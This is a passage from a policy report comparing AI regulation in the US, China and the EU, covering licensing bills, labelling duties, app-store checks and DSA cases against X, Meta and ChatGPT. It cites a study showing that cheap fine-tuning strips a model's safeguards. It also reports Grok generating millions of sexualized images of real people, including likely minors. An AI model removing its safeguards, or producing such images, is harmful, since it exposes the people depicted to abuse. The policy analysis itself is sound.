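- The **FRONTIER Act**, in Representative Lori Trahan's revised version, is the least prescriptive. It would use independent organizations to check models and sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains, had requirements that varied with the developer's size, including audits and incident reports.
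- The **MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would create a licensing system. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organizations would do the checking here as well.
- The **SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards. Developers would also be liable when a model takes unintended actions against third parties, and the regulator could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities.

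The SAFE AI Act fits the Medicare case best. It covers testing before internal deployment, and its liability rule could let the owner of a hacked server sue the developer even if no distributor was involved. However, most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model.

A narrower proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). That makes sense for a model on the developer's own servers, but the developer can't shut down a copy that someone has downloaded.

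The prospects of all these bills are uncertain. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). A plan described in June in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) would have overridden state rules. None of the three December bills would displace stronger state laws, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act could remain in force alongside them. Separately, a White House body called the SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

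### Firms that modify models

Every law in the table assumes that the original developer's safety work survives, but it often doesn't. Williams and her co-authors use "downstream developer" for anyone who modifies another company's model, by training it further or by building tools around it. Such a firm can raise the risk by making the model more capable or by weakening its safeguards, and it may do either by accident. For example, a company that improves a model's chemistry skills to help drug researchers may also make the model more useful to poisoners.

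Removing a model's safeguards can cost very little. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) reports that further training on just 10 harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, stripped the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The paper also found that training on harmless data could weaken a model's safeguards, though less severely. GPT-3.5 Turbo was a closed model retrained through OpenAI's own service, so OpenAI could in principle inspect the training examples, test the modified model and refuse to run it. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of these things after release.

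Williams and colleagues compare three responses. The first is to directly regulate those who modify models, for example by requiring them to test for new dangerous abilities and report incidents. But they range from individuals to large corporations, are numerous and spread around the world, and may lack the information about the original model needed for good testing.

The second response is to make the original developer guard against later changes, by restricting some modifications or building safeguards that are harder to remove. This keeps the number of regulated companies small, but the original developer can't foresee every modification and might respond to the duty by forbidding useful ones. The third response is to publish voluntary guidance or clarify how existing liability law applies to firms that modify models, instead of writing new rules. According to the paper, this may not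 be enough.

They recommend combining parts of all three. Governments should issue guidance now, include protection against harmful modifications in any rules for original developers, and add targeted duties for modifying firms only where those firms can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

Current law barely covers firms that modify models. Under guidelines the European Commission published in 2025, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original. California counts a company as a frontier developer only if it has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations itself. These thresholds spare thousands of small firms from rules designed for very large companies. But the amount of computing is the wrong measure for this purpose, because a modification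 that removes a model's safeguards can use less than $0.20 of computing, far below both thresholds.

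## China: labelling and checking duties at every layer

China's AI rules avoid this problem because they depend on what a service does, not on the amount of computing. The maker of a small face-swapping app therefore has duties even if it spent almost nothing on the model. The company offering the app has to check its users and mark what the app produces. The app store has to check the company's paperwork, and the social platform has to look for the marks and label the post.

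The argument for this arrangement is that each company can do something the others can't. The generating tool has to add a mark before a platform can read it, and viewers won't know about a mark hidden in a file unless a platform reads it and tells them.

Most of these duties are in the Deep Synthesis Provisions, in force since 10 January 2023, and the Labelling Measures, in force since 1 September 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, leads enforcement of both.

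### The service provider has the most to do

"Deep synthesis" means using deep learning and similar techniques to generate or edit text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes, so the term covers chatbots as well as deepfakes. The Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) put most duties on service providers. Article 7 gives them "primary responsibility" for information security, which includes having systems for user registration, algorithm review, fraud prevention and emergencies. Later articles are more specific:

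- **Identity (Article 9).** Providers must verify each user's real identity, for example with a mobile number or identity card number. Unverified users may not publish anything through the service.
- **Review (Article 10).** Providers must review what users put in and what comes out, using software or staff. They must keep logs and a database of features that help to identify "illegal and negative content". When they find such content, they must report it to the authorities and act against the user, for example by closing the account.
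- **Assessment (Article 15).** Providers must regularly review their algorithms. Tools that generate or edit faces or voices need a security assessment, as do tools that might affect national security or the nation's image.
- **Marks (Articles 16 and 17).** Everything the service produces must carry a mark that doesn't get in the user's way. Content that could mislead people, such as a cloned voice or a swapped face, also needs a conspicuous label.
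- **Filing (Article 19).** Services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people must register with the authorities, a step known as filing, and display their filing number.

A model developer that supplies someone else's app probably counts as a "technical supporter", which the Provisions define only as anyone giving technical support to such a service. Technical supporters share the assessment and filing duties, but Articles 9 and 10 don't apply to them. This makes some sense because the company running the app holds the user accounts and sees the prompts.

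Article 14 is the rule most relevant to fake nudes. It requires a provider whose tool edits faces to prompt the user to notify the person in the picture and get that person's separate consent. But the provider doesn't have to confirm that the person agreed, so a user can ignore the prompt. In other ways, the provider is better placed than most Western companies, because it has to review the photo and the output and should know who made the request. None of this helps if the provider's business is selling fake nudes, which is one reason to give app stores a duty too.

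### What an app store has to check

Article 13 requires app stores to review apps before listing them and to keep managing them afterwards. A store must check whether a deep synthesis app has its security assessment and filing. If the app breaks the rules, the store must refuse to list it, warn its maker, suspend it or remove it.

This duty meets Kraakman's condition of affordable detection, because a store employee can look up a filing number in minutes. But a filing shows only that a company has registered, not what the app will do with a particular photograph or whether the maker has changed the app since.

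China also defines app distribution broadly. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions for the Administration of Information Services of Mobile Internet Applications* (2022) regulate apps in general. Zhou Junwu, a lawyer interviewed by Asian Legal Business, said they extend to browser plug-ins and to mini-programs, which are small apps that run inside a larger one such as WeChat. A nudify tool that moves from Huawei's app store to a mini-program therefore still has a distributor with duties, but no store has to approve it if it moves to an ordinary website.

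The penalty for an app store that ignores these duties is hard to find. Article 22 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions sets out consequences for service providers and technical supporters but not for app stores. The 2022 app rules don't fill this gap because, according to Zhou, they create no new liability and leave violations to other laws.

The penalties are in the National People's Congress' *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025), whose amended version took effect on 1 January 2026. Article 50 requires companies that offer software downloads to "perform security management obligations". If a store knows that an app contains malware or banned information, it must stop serving the app's maker, delete the material, keep records and tell the authorities. Article 69 sets the fines, converted here at 6.8 yuan to the dollar:

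| Seriousness of the breach | Fine on the company | Fine on the managers responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | A warning, and possibly $7,000 to $74,000 | None |
| Serious, or the company refuses to correct it | $74,000 to $294,000 | $7,000 to $29,000 |
| Exceptionally severe consequences | $294,000 to $1.5 million | $29,000 to $147,000 |

Even the top fine is small for a company like Huawei. The authorities can also suspend the business or revoke its licence in the two more serious cases, which is a far greater threat.

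Article 50's specific duty to remove an app depends on what the store knows. A store that never checks an app's filing, and so doesn't know the app is illegal, has plainly failed to do what Article 13 requires, but it could argue that it broke no duty under Article 50. Whether that argument succeeds depends on how broadly the regulator reads "security management obligations", a phrase Article 50 doesn't define.

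### How a platform labels a video

The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) set out what happens to content after it is made. They distinguish explicit labels, which people can see or hear, from implicit labels, which are machine-readable marks in the file.

A service provider must put the implicit label in the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with the picture or sound. The label identifies the content as synthetic and gives the provider's name or code and a reference number. The Measures also encourage digital watermarks but don't require them. A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), took effect on the same day as the Measures and covers both kinds of label in more detail.

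Article 6 requires a platform to check each upload for the implicit label. What it must tell viewers depends on the evidence it finds:

| What the platform finds | What it tells viewers |
|---|---|
| Metadata identifying the content as AI-generated | The content is AI-generated |
| No such metadata, but the uploader declares that AI made it | The content might be AI-generated |
| No metadata and no declaration, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected of being AI-generated |
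| None of these | Nothing |

A man who wants views uses a Chinese app to make a video of a dam bursting. The app has already verified his phone number. It must put a notice on the video's opening screen or beside the player, and a mark in the metadata. If he asks for a copy without the notice, Article 9 of the Measures lets the app give him one if the user agreement makes clear that he is now responsible for labelling and the app keeps the relevant logs for at least six months. This exception covers only the visible label, so the metadata should still contain the mark.

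He uploads the file to Douyin, a large short-video platform, without mentioning AI. Douyin finds the mark and must tell viewers that the video is AI-generated, regardless of his wishes.

Now suppose that he plays the video on his laptop and films the screen with his phone. The phone creates a new file without the app's mark. Article 10 still requires him to declare that AI made the video, and if he does, viewers learn that it might be AI-generated. If he doesn't, whether the video gets a label depends on Douyin's detection software. The software might detect part of the app's logo in a corner, or water that moves strangely, and then Douyin must label the video as suspected AI content. If it detects nothing, the fake dam burst appears without a label and looks like real news footage.

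When Douyin adds one of the three labels, it must also write its own name and a reference number into the file's metadata. The next platform to receive the file can then read this information, but it is lost if someone films the screen again.

So the procedure works best on people who aren't trying very hard to deceive anyone. If a user carelessly reposts a marked file, the platform automatically labels it accurately. But a determined user can strip the mark in under a minute, and the platform then has to rely on detection, which audits of Western platforms also suggest is difficult. Files made with an open-weight model run at home may never have had a mark.

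The Measures require less of app stores. Under Article 7, a store reviewing an app must ask whether it offers generative AI and, if so, check the materials on how it labels content. The article doesn't require the store to test the app. A maker who falsely answers no could get past this check, though the lie would be easy to spot if the app obviously generates images.

### Recommender systems and AI companions

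China regulated recommender systems before it regulated deepfakes. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Internet Information Service Algorithm Recommendation Management Regulations* (2021) took effect on 1 March 2022. A platform that finds synthetic content without a conspicuous label must add one before spreading it further. Platforms must also let users turn off personalized recommendations. Other parts of the regulations have little to do with safety. For example, platforms must promote information that fits "mainstream" values in prominent places such as home pages and lists of popular searches.

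A recent campaign against microdramas, very short soap operas made for phones, shows how far the state will go in directing recommendations. Landymore (2026), in *China Declares War on AI Slop, Deletes a Year's Worth of Microdramas*, reports that the National Radio and Television Administration told platforms in early December to make low-quality microdramas less prominent in trending lists, search results and recommendations. More than 90% of the microdramas released in the first eight months of 2026 were AI-generated. The administration had already removed 195,000 for vulgarity and 280,000 for being formulaic, along with 42,000 videos that used people's faces or voices without permission. It is much harder to say who is harmed by a formulaic plot than by the use of someone's face without permission, which harms that person.

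The newest rules cover AI services that imitate a person and form an emotional relationship with the user, such as a chatbot that plays a boyfriend. The CAC and four other government bodies issued them on 10 April 2026, to take effect on 15 July (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*). They limit how the models behave and hold providers liable if they don't comply (Duball, *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*). As with deep synthesis apps, app stores must check that a companion app has its security assessment and filing.

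Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a commentary supporting the rules, identifies emotional dependence as one of the risks behind them. An app store is badly placed to spot dependence because it develops over months of private conversation, which the provider can read but the store can't. The store's check may keep out companies that never submitted to an assessment, but if an approved companion app starts discouraging a lonely teenager from seeing friends, only the provider is likely to notice.

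### What the authorities have done

The CAC and its local offices were removing AI content before the Labelling Measures took effect. TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) describes a campaign that began in late April 2025 and targeted one-click undressing tools, among other things. By mid-June, Shanghai's regulator had reported the removal of more than 820,000 posts and about 2,700 AI agents.

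The first known penalties under the Labelling Measures targeted apps. On 25 November 2025 (the date given in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals*), the CAC announced action against apps that had failed to label AI content properly. MLex's *China moves against mobile apps over lapses in AI-content labeling rules* (2025) reports that the authorities summoned the operators of "a batch of" apps, ordered corrections, and removed apps from stores or shut them down. The regulator's phrase does not specify how many apps were involved.

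In February 2026, the authorities acted against people who posted unlabelled AI content. TechNode reported penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items. The violations included invented incidents and impersonations of public figures. *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (Li, 2026) reports that the posts came from the biggest platforms, including Weibo, Douyin and WeChat.

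On 28 April, the CAC announced that it had punished three services. TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026) names them as the video editor CapCut, the chatbot app Maoxiang and the image and video generator Dreamina AI. Their main business is making content, so these cases were mostly about the service provider's duty, even though news reports called them platforms. The penalties were mild: interviews with regulators, orders to fix the problem, warnings, and action against the individuals responsible.

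A few days later, the authorities were reported to have removed more than 98,000 accounts over unlabelled AI content. This figure is weaker evidence because its source, the OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, is an AI-written summary in an incident database. The summary doesn't give the period the total covers, so it may include the accounts from February.

A broader campaign against AI misuse had begun in April 2026. In its first phase, the authorities acted against more than 14,000 AI products (including websites, apps and agents) and 26,000 accounts, and removed over 6 million items, according to the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社 in *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026). The authorities also took down just nine open-source datasets, but this was the only action in these announcements that affected the materials people use to build their own models.

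By 2 September, the second phase had removed another 5.61 million items and dealt with 49,000 accounts and more than 2,400 websites and apps. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) describes changes at several layers. Chatbot companies tightened their review of training data and outputs, and social platforms expanded their databases for recognizing manipulated faces and cloned voices. The app stores run by Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo set stricter standards for app makers and rechecked apps already on sale, which can catch apps that changed after their first review.

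None of these announcements lists an app store among the companies punished. Either the stores are complying with the law, or the authorities prefer to correct them in private.

### Why the counts don't show success

These numbers measure how much the authorities and platforms have done, so they don't show how much unlabelled AI content remains. For a rough sense of scale, Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) reports that people in China made more than 2 billion AI-generated audio and video clips in 2025, 14 times as many as the year before. The 543,000 items removed in February equal less than 0.03% of that total.

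That percentage isn't a failure rate either, because many of the 2 billion clips were properly labelled, many were never shared, and the February total may include text and pictures. A rise in removals is just as ambiguous, since it could mean more violations, better detection or official pressure before a holiday.

Measuring success would require a random sample of posts and a reliable way to tell which ones AI had made. The CAC's closest figure comes from a drive to label short videos, which covered staged dramas as well as AI content. *中央网信办从严处置一批短视频内容标注不规范的账号和平台* (新华网, Xinhua's Chinese website, 2026) reports that major platforms corrected or added labels 1.275 million times in about two months. They also removed 241,000 videos. Many labels were therefore wrong or missing at least eight months after the Labelling Measures took effect, although an unknown share of those videos had nothing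 to do with AI.

### The case for covering the whole chain

Despite the weak evidence on results, there is a good argument for the design. The platform's labelling work depends on the service provider's, whereas in the earlier example of a model filter and app-store screening, a second duty added little because both stopped the same misuse.

Suppose 1,000 AI videos reach a platform (all figures here are invented). If AI apps have to mark their files, 700 of the videos arrive with the mark intact and the platform labels them all. Uploaders declare 60 of the other 300, and detection software finds half of the remaining 240, which leaves 120 without a label. If AI apps don't have to mark anything, the platform starts with 1,000 unmarked videos. At the same rates, uploaders declare 200 and the software finds 400, which leaves 400 without a label. If the apps add hidden marks but the platform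 has no duty to read them, viewers learn nothing from the marks.

App stores make it harder for apps that ignore the marking rule to find customers. Involving several companies also keeps one careless company from ruining the whole system. If CapCut fails to mark a video, Douyin's software may still catch it, though this backup is less independent because ByteDance owns both.

Supporters add that a label is a mild remedy, because people can still post and watch the labelled video. In its report on the April penalties, Xinhua argued that labelling "restores transparency without stifling innovation", and described the hidden metadata as a way to trace responsibility.

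The rules don't quite cover every layer. Neither the Deep Synthesis Provisions nor the Labelling Measures explicitly mention model hosts, and it is unclear whether a site that only stores a model for download counts as a technical supporter. A person who runs a downloaded model at home has duties as a user, but no provider enforces them.

### Censorship and real names

The most serious objection is that the same duties enforce political censorship. Article 4 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions requires services to follow the "correct political direction", and Article 6 forbids using them to harm the nation's image. The Cybersecurity Law prohibits spreading false information online to disrupt the economy, but it also prohibits inciting "subversion of state power". Platforms must delete banned information when they find it, keep records and report it. A system built to detect fake disaster videos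 can also find jokes about the leadership, and Chinese law may require the company to use it that way.

The September campaign statement mixes the categories. *中央网信办深入开展"清朗·整治AI应用乱象"专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), published by the state news site 中国网, lists accounts that had faked scenes of disasters and rescues, and others that had swapped public figures' faces into vulgar videos. But its first case concerns accounts that had used AI to rework classic novels such as *Journey to the West* and radically change the main characters' personalities. The statement gives only one total for all removals, so nobody outside the government can tell how many of the 5.61 million protected anyone from fraud or abuse.

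A separate campaign mainly targets AI remakes of screen classics, including films and series about history, the revolution and national heroes. According to 环球网's *9月清理"AI魔改"违规视频近1.3万条 处置违规账号30余个* (2026), platforms removed nearly 13,000 videos under the campaign in September 2026. Some may have been disturbing cartoons aimed at children, which the campaign also covers. But the same rule also applies to a satirist who gives a revolutionary hero a silly voice.

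Real-name registration extends the risk to individual users. The Cybersecurity Law already requires identity checks for anyone who publishes or sends messages online, with fines of up to 500,000 yuan (about $74,000) for companies that skip them. The Deep Synthesis Provisions extend those checks to AI tools. A label's metadata identifies the provider and the piece of content but doesn't have to name the user. However, the provider has logs and the user's verified account, so the authorities could probably trace the reference number to a person.

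That would be very useful to a woman trying to find out who made a fake nude of her, and equally useful to an official looking for whoever mocked him. *China bans 11 online activities under tighter rules to curb rumours, cyberbullies* (Zheng, 2026) reports that police punished two internet users for trolling a village official over "gold" earrings. AI doesn't seem to have played any part in that case, but it shows that even a minor online offence can attract the police.

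Another country could copy part of the Chinese system by requiring AI apps to mark their files and platforms to read the marks, with no identity checks and no duty to delete anything. Article 10's review of every prompt and output is much harder to copy safely, because what it catches depends entirely on what the government of the day prohibits.

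## The European Union: large platforms must assess and reduce risks

Article 8 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) bars authorities from ordering an online company to monitor everything its users post or to search generally for signs of illegal activity. A court can still order a platform to take down a particular picture.

Article 6 adds an exemption for hosting, which means storing content that users supply. A host isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, as long as it acts quickly once it finds out. If a man posts a fake nude of a colleague on Instagram, she generally can't claim damages from Meta, Instagram's owner, for the hours before anyone reported it. A clear enough complaint gives Meta the knowledge, and Meta must then remove the picture promptly or lose the exemption. (Losing it doesn't automatically make Meta liable, because she would still need a claim under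 national law.)

On their own, these rules would encourage platforms to know as little as possible. The DSA therefore also requires the largest services to assess how their service as a whole contributes to harm and take reasonable steps to reduce it, though they don't have to be responsible for every item that gets through.

The argument for this approach is mostly about scale. In an invented example, users upload 10 million pictures a day to a platform, and 1,000 of them are illegal fakes. The platform's software catches 900 of the fakes and wrongly removes 2,000 lawful pictures. If the platform had to pay for each of the 100 fakes it missed, it might make the software stricter until it caught 990 fakes and wrongly removed 50,000 lawful pictures. A regulator looking at the whole service can instead ask whether the platform recommends fakes to strangers before anyone complains, and whether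 victims can find the report button. But this does little for the women in the 100 missed pictures, who each still have to find the picture and report it.

### The yearly cycle

The risk duties apply only to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. There were 28 of these by the end of August 2026, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026). They include Apple's and Google's app stores as well as the main social platforms and search engines. The company behind each one goes through the same steps:

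| Article | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| **34: assess** | Identify the "systemic risks" of its service once a year, and again before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on them |
| **35: reduce** | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks |
| **37: audit** | Pay an independent organization to check its compliance every year, then follow the recommendations or explain why not |
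| **40: open its data** | Give approved researchers internal data for studying systemic risks, and give a wider group of researchers access to data that is already public |
| **42: report** | Send the assessments, measures and audits to regulators, and publish them without the confidential parts |
| **74: pay** | Pay up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover if the European Commission finds a breach |

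Article 34 of the DSA lists four categories of systemic risk, or society-wide harm: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to elections, public debate and public security; and harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, children or people's well-being. Some of the content behind these harms is legal, so a platform may have to act even where no post breaks the law.

Article 35 lists 11 kinds of measure, from changing the recommender system to improving content moderation. One is to mark deepfakes prominently and give users an easy way to flag them. This is weaker than the Chinese rule, which requires Douyin to label a video when it finds the hidden mark. A European platform can choose other measures if its response to the risk is good enough overall.

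Since 2 December, the AI Act has required providers of generative AI systems that were on the EU market before August 2026 to put a machine-readable mark in their output (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Providers of newer systems had to do so from the start. Neither law explicitly requires platforms to look for the mark.

Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) cites estimates of what compliance costs a single large platform. They range from $150 million, according to a technology industry group's research centre, to €260 million a year, according to the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. These costs are one reason to limit the duties to very large services.

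### What happened with Grok

The Grok case is an unusually hard test of this system because the harmful pictures came from the platform's own AI. Anyone on X could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok's public account to remove her clothes, put her in a bikini or change her pose.

Use of Grok's image feature rose sharply on 31 December 2025, after Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. In early January, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history. He didn't mention the images, but the timing suggests that X had a commercial reason not to restrict the feature.

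The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated how many of the pictures were sexual. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) describes its method. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok posted publicly on X between 29 December and 8 January, and classified them using AI and manual review. Its results appear in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*:

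| | In the sample of 20,000 | Estimate for all 4.6 million |
|---|---|---|
| Sexualized images | 12,995 (65%) | 3,002,712 |
| Sexualized images likely to show children | 101 (0.5%) | 23,338 |

A random sample of this size gives a reliable overall percentage. The figure for children is less precise because it depends on only 101 pictures, and sampling error alone could put it anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

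CCDH's definition of a sexualized picture matters more than its sampling. It counted any picture that showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid intended to look sexual. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, CCDH cautioned that it hadn't examined the original photographs or the prompts, or determined whether anyone had consented. The total would therefore include a picture made by a woman who asked Grok to edit her own photo to show her in a bikini. The three million is an estimate of sexualized pictures, and the number that were illegal or made without consent is unknown.

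Two other counts had similar results. Conger and colleagues report that their newspaper used AI models, with some manual checks, to analyze 525,000 of the images. It conservatively estimated that 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal clothing in 53% of more than 20,000 images.

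X limited image generation to paying users, then announced on 14 January that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month*. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests to show people in bikinis but still showed them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. They also found that Grok's separate app and website still made sexual content in private.

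Removal was also incomplete, with 29 of the 101 sexualized pictures of children in CCDH's sample still on X on 15 January. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that pictures from deleted posts remained available to anyone with the direct link.

It is doubtful that the hosting exemption protects X here. Article 6 covers material that users provide, but these users provided only an instruction and sometimes a photograph, and Grok made the picture. X tried to put the responsibility on users, saying in a statement quoted in TechSpot's *Grok generating thousands of AI undressing deepfakes every hour* that anyone prompting Grok for illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it. The risk duties apply to X whether or not the exemption does.

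### The investigation of X

The Commission opened a formal investigation into X on 26 January 2026. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks from Grok, including the spread of illegal content and gender-based violence, and whether X sent the Commission a special risk report before adding Grok's features to the platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). On the same day, the Commission widened an older investigation into X's recommender systems.

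Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that X had published three annual risk reports, none of which mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. After examining the legal and technical links between X and Grok, Vergnolle concluded that Grok was either part of X's service or a "related system", which the DSA also requires a platform to assess. X should therefore have covered Grok in either case.

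The reports also played down the danger to children. One described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but classified its spread on X as a "low risk item". Vergnolle found that X's efforts to protect minors focused mainly on checking ages and controlling children's access to the platform. These measures don't protect a child who has never used X but whose photograph someone else gives to Grok.

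(Vergnolle also writes that Grok produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. This goes beyond CCDH's evidence, because 23,000 is the middle of a range and CCDH's definition of sexualized pictures includes some that may not meet the legal definition of abuse material.)

Even a careful annual report might have missed an image-editing feature that launched on 29 December. To cover such cases, the DSA also requires companies to assess risks before they introduce a critical new feature. If X had considered in advance the effect of letting anyone edit a stranger's photo and post the result in the replies, it could easily have predicted the abuse, because people had used nudify apps in the same way for years.

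The case was still open on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it began, and the Commission doesn't appear to have announced preliminary findings. Verfassungsblog puts the usual length of a DSA investigation at 18 to 24 months, which would mean a result between July 2027 and January 2028.

The Commission had already fined X €120 million in December 2025 for other breaches: the misleading design of its blue checkmark, an inadequate public archive of its advertisements, and its failure to give researchers access to public data. X has not yet paid any DSA fine over Grok's pictures.

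### Scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram

X's reports left out the risk, but a company can also report a risk every year and do little about it. The Commission believes Meta did this with scam advertisements. On 3 December 2026, it announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to assess the problem properly or take effective measures against it.

In a typical scam, an advertisement shows an AI-generated video of a well-known politician who appears to have made a fortune from an investment. Users who click on it reach a fake website that asks for payment details. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), millions of scam advertisements, some using AI impersonations, received billions of views in the EU. The announcement doesn't include the number that used AI.

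Meta identified scam advertising as a risk, but the risk stayed largely unchanged through its first four annual reports. The Commission believes Meta also did too little to detect the fake accounts behind high volumes of scam advertisements, and gave users poor tools for reporting them. Meta can now examine the evidence and reply. If the Commission confirms its view, it could fine Meta up to 6% of the company's worldwide turnover.

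The case illustrates a harm that a distributor is well placed to reduce. The developer of a video model can't tell whether a clip of a politician will end up in a satire or a scam. Meta has the advertisement, the link, the advertiser's account and payment, and the complaints. The Commission wants Meta to verify its advertisers' identities and exchange warning signs with banks. Both measures would work whichever AI model the scammer used, or if the scammer used none.

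Enforcement has been slow, however. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and took 31 months to reach a preliminary finding, long enough for scammers to change their methods.

### Companies choose what to assess

The main weakness of the DSA's approach is that each company writes the first account of its own risks. It decides which products to assess, how serious each risk is and whether its response is adequate. X's silence about Grok shows why the choice of products matters, since an auditor can check the reasoning about the risks in a report and still miss a product that the company left out.

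The yearly audit should help, but the company chooses and pays the auditor. Auditors also have no official list of good practices to measure companies against. The DSA requires the European Board for Digital Services (2026), a group of national regulators, to publish best practices with the Commission each year. In its second report, from July 2026, the Board describes what companies do without calling any of it "best" or even "good", and warns readers not to treat the report as guidance on compliance.

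The same report notes that AI-generated sexual deepfakes have spread widely on some very large platforms. Regulators know about the problem but have been much less clear about which measures a platform must take.

Self-assessment is stronger under the DSA than under California's SB 53, where a developer sets its own safety standard and then has to follow it. The Commission can decide that a platform's assessment is too narrow or its measures too weak. It can also act when a report is missing, without proving that any particular picture was illegal. Platforms must also publish their assessments, and Vergnolle could discover that X had ignored Grok only because of this requirement.

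There are signs that the Commission will use these powers. Sarah K's CCDH article *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026) says the EU is testing companies' risk assessments, particularly on children's safety and addictive design. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* applies similar scrutiny to a recommender system.

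Critics worry that the Commission may not act firmly or soon enough. It is the main enforcer of these duties but also a political body, and it faces pressure from the United States, which has attacked the DSA as discriminatory and imposed visa bans on Europeans involved in regulating technology. Verfassungsblog suggests considering independent oversight to protect cases from that pressure.

A clearer rule on scope would help in the meantime. Vergnolle wants the Commission to specify what counts as a related system and to stop platforms from leaving built-in services out of their assessments. For example, the Commission could require every platform to assess any AI tool that users can operate from inside it. Such a rule would have required X to assess Grok, though X could still have underestimated its risks.

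The scope of these assessments will soon matter more, because the amended AI Act makes a large platform's DSA assessment the starting point for examining any AI system built into the platform. The Commission's AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. But under a recital (an explanatory passage) in the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), regulators may use information gathered under either the DSA or the AI Act to enforce the other only if the company agrees. A company that leaves its chatbot out of its DSA report could therefore delay scrutiny under both laws.

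### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) calls this a first for an AI chatbot. OpenAI had reported that 159.1 million people a month in the EU used ChatGPT's search function, more than three times the threshold for designation. The new duties start in January 2027.

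OpenAI trains the model behind ChatGPT, so a law written for distributors now applies to a developer. OpenAI already has duties under Article 55 of the AI Act as the developer of a highly capable model. The DSA adds duties for the service people use, including how it chooses its sources and displays advertisements. The DSA also gives outside researchers a right to data, which Article 55 does not.

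The Commission reasons that ChatGPT can search the web and combine what it finds into an answer. Under the DSA, a search engine must let people search more or less the whole web, but it can return results "in any format", so a written summary with links can qualify, just as a list of links does.

However, ChatGPT often answers from what the model learned in training, without searching. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) cites an estimate that ChatGPT uses search for 46% of queries. If the designation covers only search, more than half of its queries could fall outside the risk duties.

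A teenager might talk to ChatGPT about self-harm every night for months. If the chat function is covered, OpenAI must assess how such conversations affect children's mental health and reduce the risk. If it isn't, OpenAI might have to consider only the conversations in which ChatGPT looked something up.

Lorente and Gardhouse argue that the chat function is itself a search engine because it meets the same need for information and draws on knowledge stored in the model. This seems a stretch, since a model answering from stored knowledge isn't searching any websites. They also acknowledge a difficulty with counting users, because the DSA counts people who see information that a search engine has "indexed", which normally means collected and organized from websites.

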